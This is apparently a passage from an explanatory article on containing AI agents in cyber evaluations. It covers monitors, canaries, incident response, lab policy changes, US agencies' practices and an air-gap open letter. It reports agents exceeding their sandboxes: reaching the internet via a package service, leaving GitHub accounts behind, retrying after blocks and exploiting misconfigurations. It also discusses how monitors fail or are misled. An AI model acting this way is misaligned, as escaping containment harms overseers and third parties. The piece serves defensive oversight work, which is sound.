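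Blocking one action doesn't always stop a model from trying again, but ending the run does. In a limited number of replays, Mythos 5 often responded to a block by trying something similar, while Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real target.

Monitoring must also account for what the task allows. The classifiers on Anthropic's public model Fable 5 flag so much ordinary security work that nobody could run a cyber evaluation with them on. Permitted and prohibited actions are easier to tell apart in source-code tests, because the agent may freely attack the program under test and has no legitimate reason to contact anything else.

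A broken monitor produces no alerts, so its failure can be mistaken for good behavior by the agent. The US agencies therefore want policies for shutting agents down when a monitor fails or is tampered with, according to a summary of the practices by The Vanguard USA. During a long run, the evaluator can send the monitor a harmless fake violation every few minutes and stop the run if no alert follows. This wouldn't help with a monitor that is running but misclassifies the agent's actions.

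The agencies also suggest canaries, which are decoys placed where an agent shouldn't be, such as a fake password stored on the host. If anyone tries to use the password, the evaluator knows that something has left the sandbox, but an agent that never finds it won't be detected this way.

### After the run

Evaluators usually delete the machine after each attempt, but if something has gone wrong, deletion destroys the evidence. In that case, they should freeze the machine and copy its memory, disk and logs to storage that no agent can reach before deleting it. The US practices also cover preserving the model's weights and the test environment, as far as investigators need them. Deleting the machine doesn't remove anything an agent has left elsewhere, such as the GitHub accounts that later agents found in AISI's tests.

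The evaluator has to keep the logs for a long time, because incidents can take months to discover. A letter to Anthropic published by the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complains that the April incident went undetected for roughly three months. It adds that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggests that the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic didn't find the January incident until August. Its first search had missed a set of transcripts from machines with internet access, and staff found the gap while collecting material for METR.

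Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside its cyber tests. A first pass selected the 9.2 million, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. The result is reassuring, but a model did most of the reading, and Anthropic's own tests had shown that a model's reasoning can mislead a monitor.

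Before restarting a run, the evaluator should check that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown controls work, and someone senior should accept the remaining risk. At OpenAI in July, a restart check that covered only known flaws would have passed, but agents soon got through the rebuilt package service. The evaluator also needs to ask whether the component that failed is needed.

### An unexpected outbound request

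Suppose 50 agents are searching the invented photo library for a zero-day, each in its own virtual machine configured to have no network card. Two hours into the test, the host records a request from one of the machines for the address of an outside website.

The alarm freezes that machine and cuts the scaffold's connection to the model. It also pauses the other 49 attempts, because they started from the same image and may have the same fault. The machine had a network connection that it shouldn't have had, which is reason enough to stop before the person on call knows whether the request was harmless.

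Investigators then have to establish what the request reached and what caused it. The host's records show that the lookup received no reply and that no other traffic left any of the 50 machines. An update to the virtualisation software had added a network card to every new machine by default. The outbound test before the run had passed because a firewall blocked the addresses it tried, but the test script did not check for a network card.

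The commands before the request show that the agent was running the library's own tests, one of which tries to download sample photos, so the agent had done nothing wrong. Under the US agencies' definitions, this would count as a near-miss, an event that causes no incident but creates a foreseeable risk of one. If the agent had looked for a way out despite instructions not to, the agencies would probably call it a control incident, even if it reached nothing.

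The cause is innocent, but the test stays stopped because another agent could find the network card if it were left in place. The evaluator removes the card, deletes the download from the test script, adds a check for network cards and sets off the alarm to confirm that it works. A second person then approves the restart. The evaluator can keep the findings from the first two hours because the records show that no information came in. If the sample photos had arrived, the evaluator would have to discard that agent's attempt and run it again, because one of the photos might have been a published proof of concept.

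### What Anthropic, AISI and OpenAI changed

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review. It acknowledges that until then it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It says its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

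The new rules apply to every organisation that tests Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced safeguards. By default, the sandbox may connect only to the model's API. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator first work out whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that exceeds its permitted scope. Anthropic has also moved its riskiest internal cyber tests to stronger isolation. When it checked its recent internal evaluations, it found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox, though models had exploited several configuration mistakes.

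In early July, AISI described using leading models to search its research platform for misconfigurations. Such a search would not have prevented the incident later that month, because AISI had opened the connection on purpose. AISI is adding network controls to its cyber ranges, and on 1 October it published an update on the security changes to its evaluations and the work that remained.

OpenAI's repairs in early July were narrower because they left the sandboxes connected to the package service, a connection Anthropic's default would have removed.

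### The US agencies' ten practices

The US document uses "super intelligence" for what most people call "artificial intelligence". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that a recent executive order requires agencies to use the term. The practices are voluntary and mainly address organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

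| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls. 2. Prepare the organisation and its staff to respond. |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Validate and secure the monitors. |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Limit and shut down undesired activity. |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume. |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify the government. 10. Share information publicly. |

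The agencies define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break the operator's explicit or implicit limits. Including implicit limits matters because none of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents said which systems were in scope. If the definition covered only explicit limits, a company could argue that its model had broken no rule.

The agencies are less strict about networks than Anthropic is. They recommend a strict allowlist where possible, with all necessary traffic passing through a monitored gateway. They also tell operators to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. OpenAI's package service shows why operators need both pieces of advice, since a gateway is also software that an agent can attack.

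TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, objects that NIST's document addresses the organisations running the agents but not those the agents break into. According to the article, OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach. The article also points out that the monitoring NIST recommends covers the model, the scaffold, the host and the network, but not the accounts and access keys through which an agent acts on other systems. This gap matters little for a source-code test, where the agent should have no accounts, but much more on a cyber range with internet access.

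Companies that follow the practices would voluntarily report control incidents and near-misses to NIST and the NSA, beyond what the law already requires. The Vanguard USA also mentions a Senate bill that would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

### Disconnection by default

Scientists went further in an open letter that same month. *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*, a dpa-AFX report, counted 463 signatories from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The Greek news site Infocom later counted 499. The signatories ask organisations that develop, deploy or test models capable of cyberattacks to adopt "high-assurance containment systems" immediately and to "initially default to air gapping". An international body would then develop standards for giving such models more access. Companies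 would have to report containment failures to that body, and the reports would eventually become public.

The signatories also blame poor security practice. Lowyat.NET's *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes the letter's description of some incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who didn't sign, takes a similar view. The Russian-language article *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026) reports that he called the incidents engineering failures, not evidence of an existential threat. It also reports that Henna Virkkunen, who is responsible for technology policy at the European Commission, thinks the EU's AI Act already gives enough protection. Supporting disconnection is consistent with LeCun's description, because disconnection is an engineering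 remedy.

The proposal would have helped more in some cases than in others. An air gap would have kept OpenAI's agents off the internet, since they reached it through the package service. Disconnecting machines by default would have made AISI justify its open connection, though AISI had reasons for it and might have obtained an exception. In the Irregular cases, everyone already believed the machines were offline, so a stricter default would have changed nothing unless someone had also checked the connection. A physical gap makes that check easier, because a person can see whether a cable is plugged in.

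Isolation makes most source-code tests slightly less realistic, and it affects tests of attacks on whole networks more. The letter also covers deployment, where isolation would be much more disruptive because many customers use these models on connected computers.

Reports of the letter differ on what an air gap is. NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* describes it as physical disconnection, while dpa-AFX also includes logical isolation, in which software keeps the systems apart. The difference matters because most tests need a channel between the sandbox and the model. Anthropic's default permits that channel, so it is not a physical air gap.

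An outside evaluator working behind a physical air gap could test only open-weight models, unless a company handed over its weights. Most companies would probably refuse, because someone could steal any extra copy. Outside evaluators would then have to work on the companies' premises or stop testing the strongest closed models. The public would lose some independent evidence about the models that most need checking.

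For an ordinary source-code test, a sandbox with no network card and a single monitored channel to the model gives most of the protection of a physical gap without that loss. The case for a physical gap is stronger when the model's safeguards are off and its task is to break the sandbox, because the program at the other end of the channel becomes an obvious target. A company running such a test on its own model already has the weights, so it can run the model and the rest of the test on physically isolated machines.
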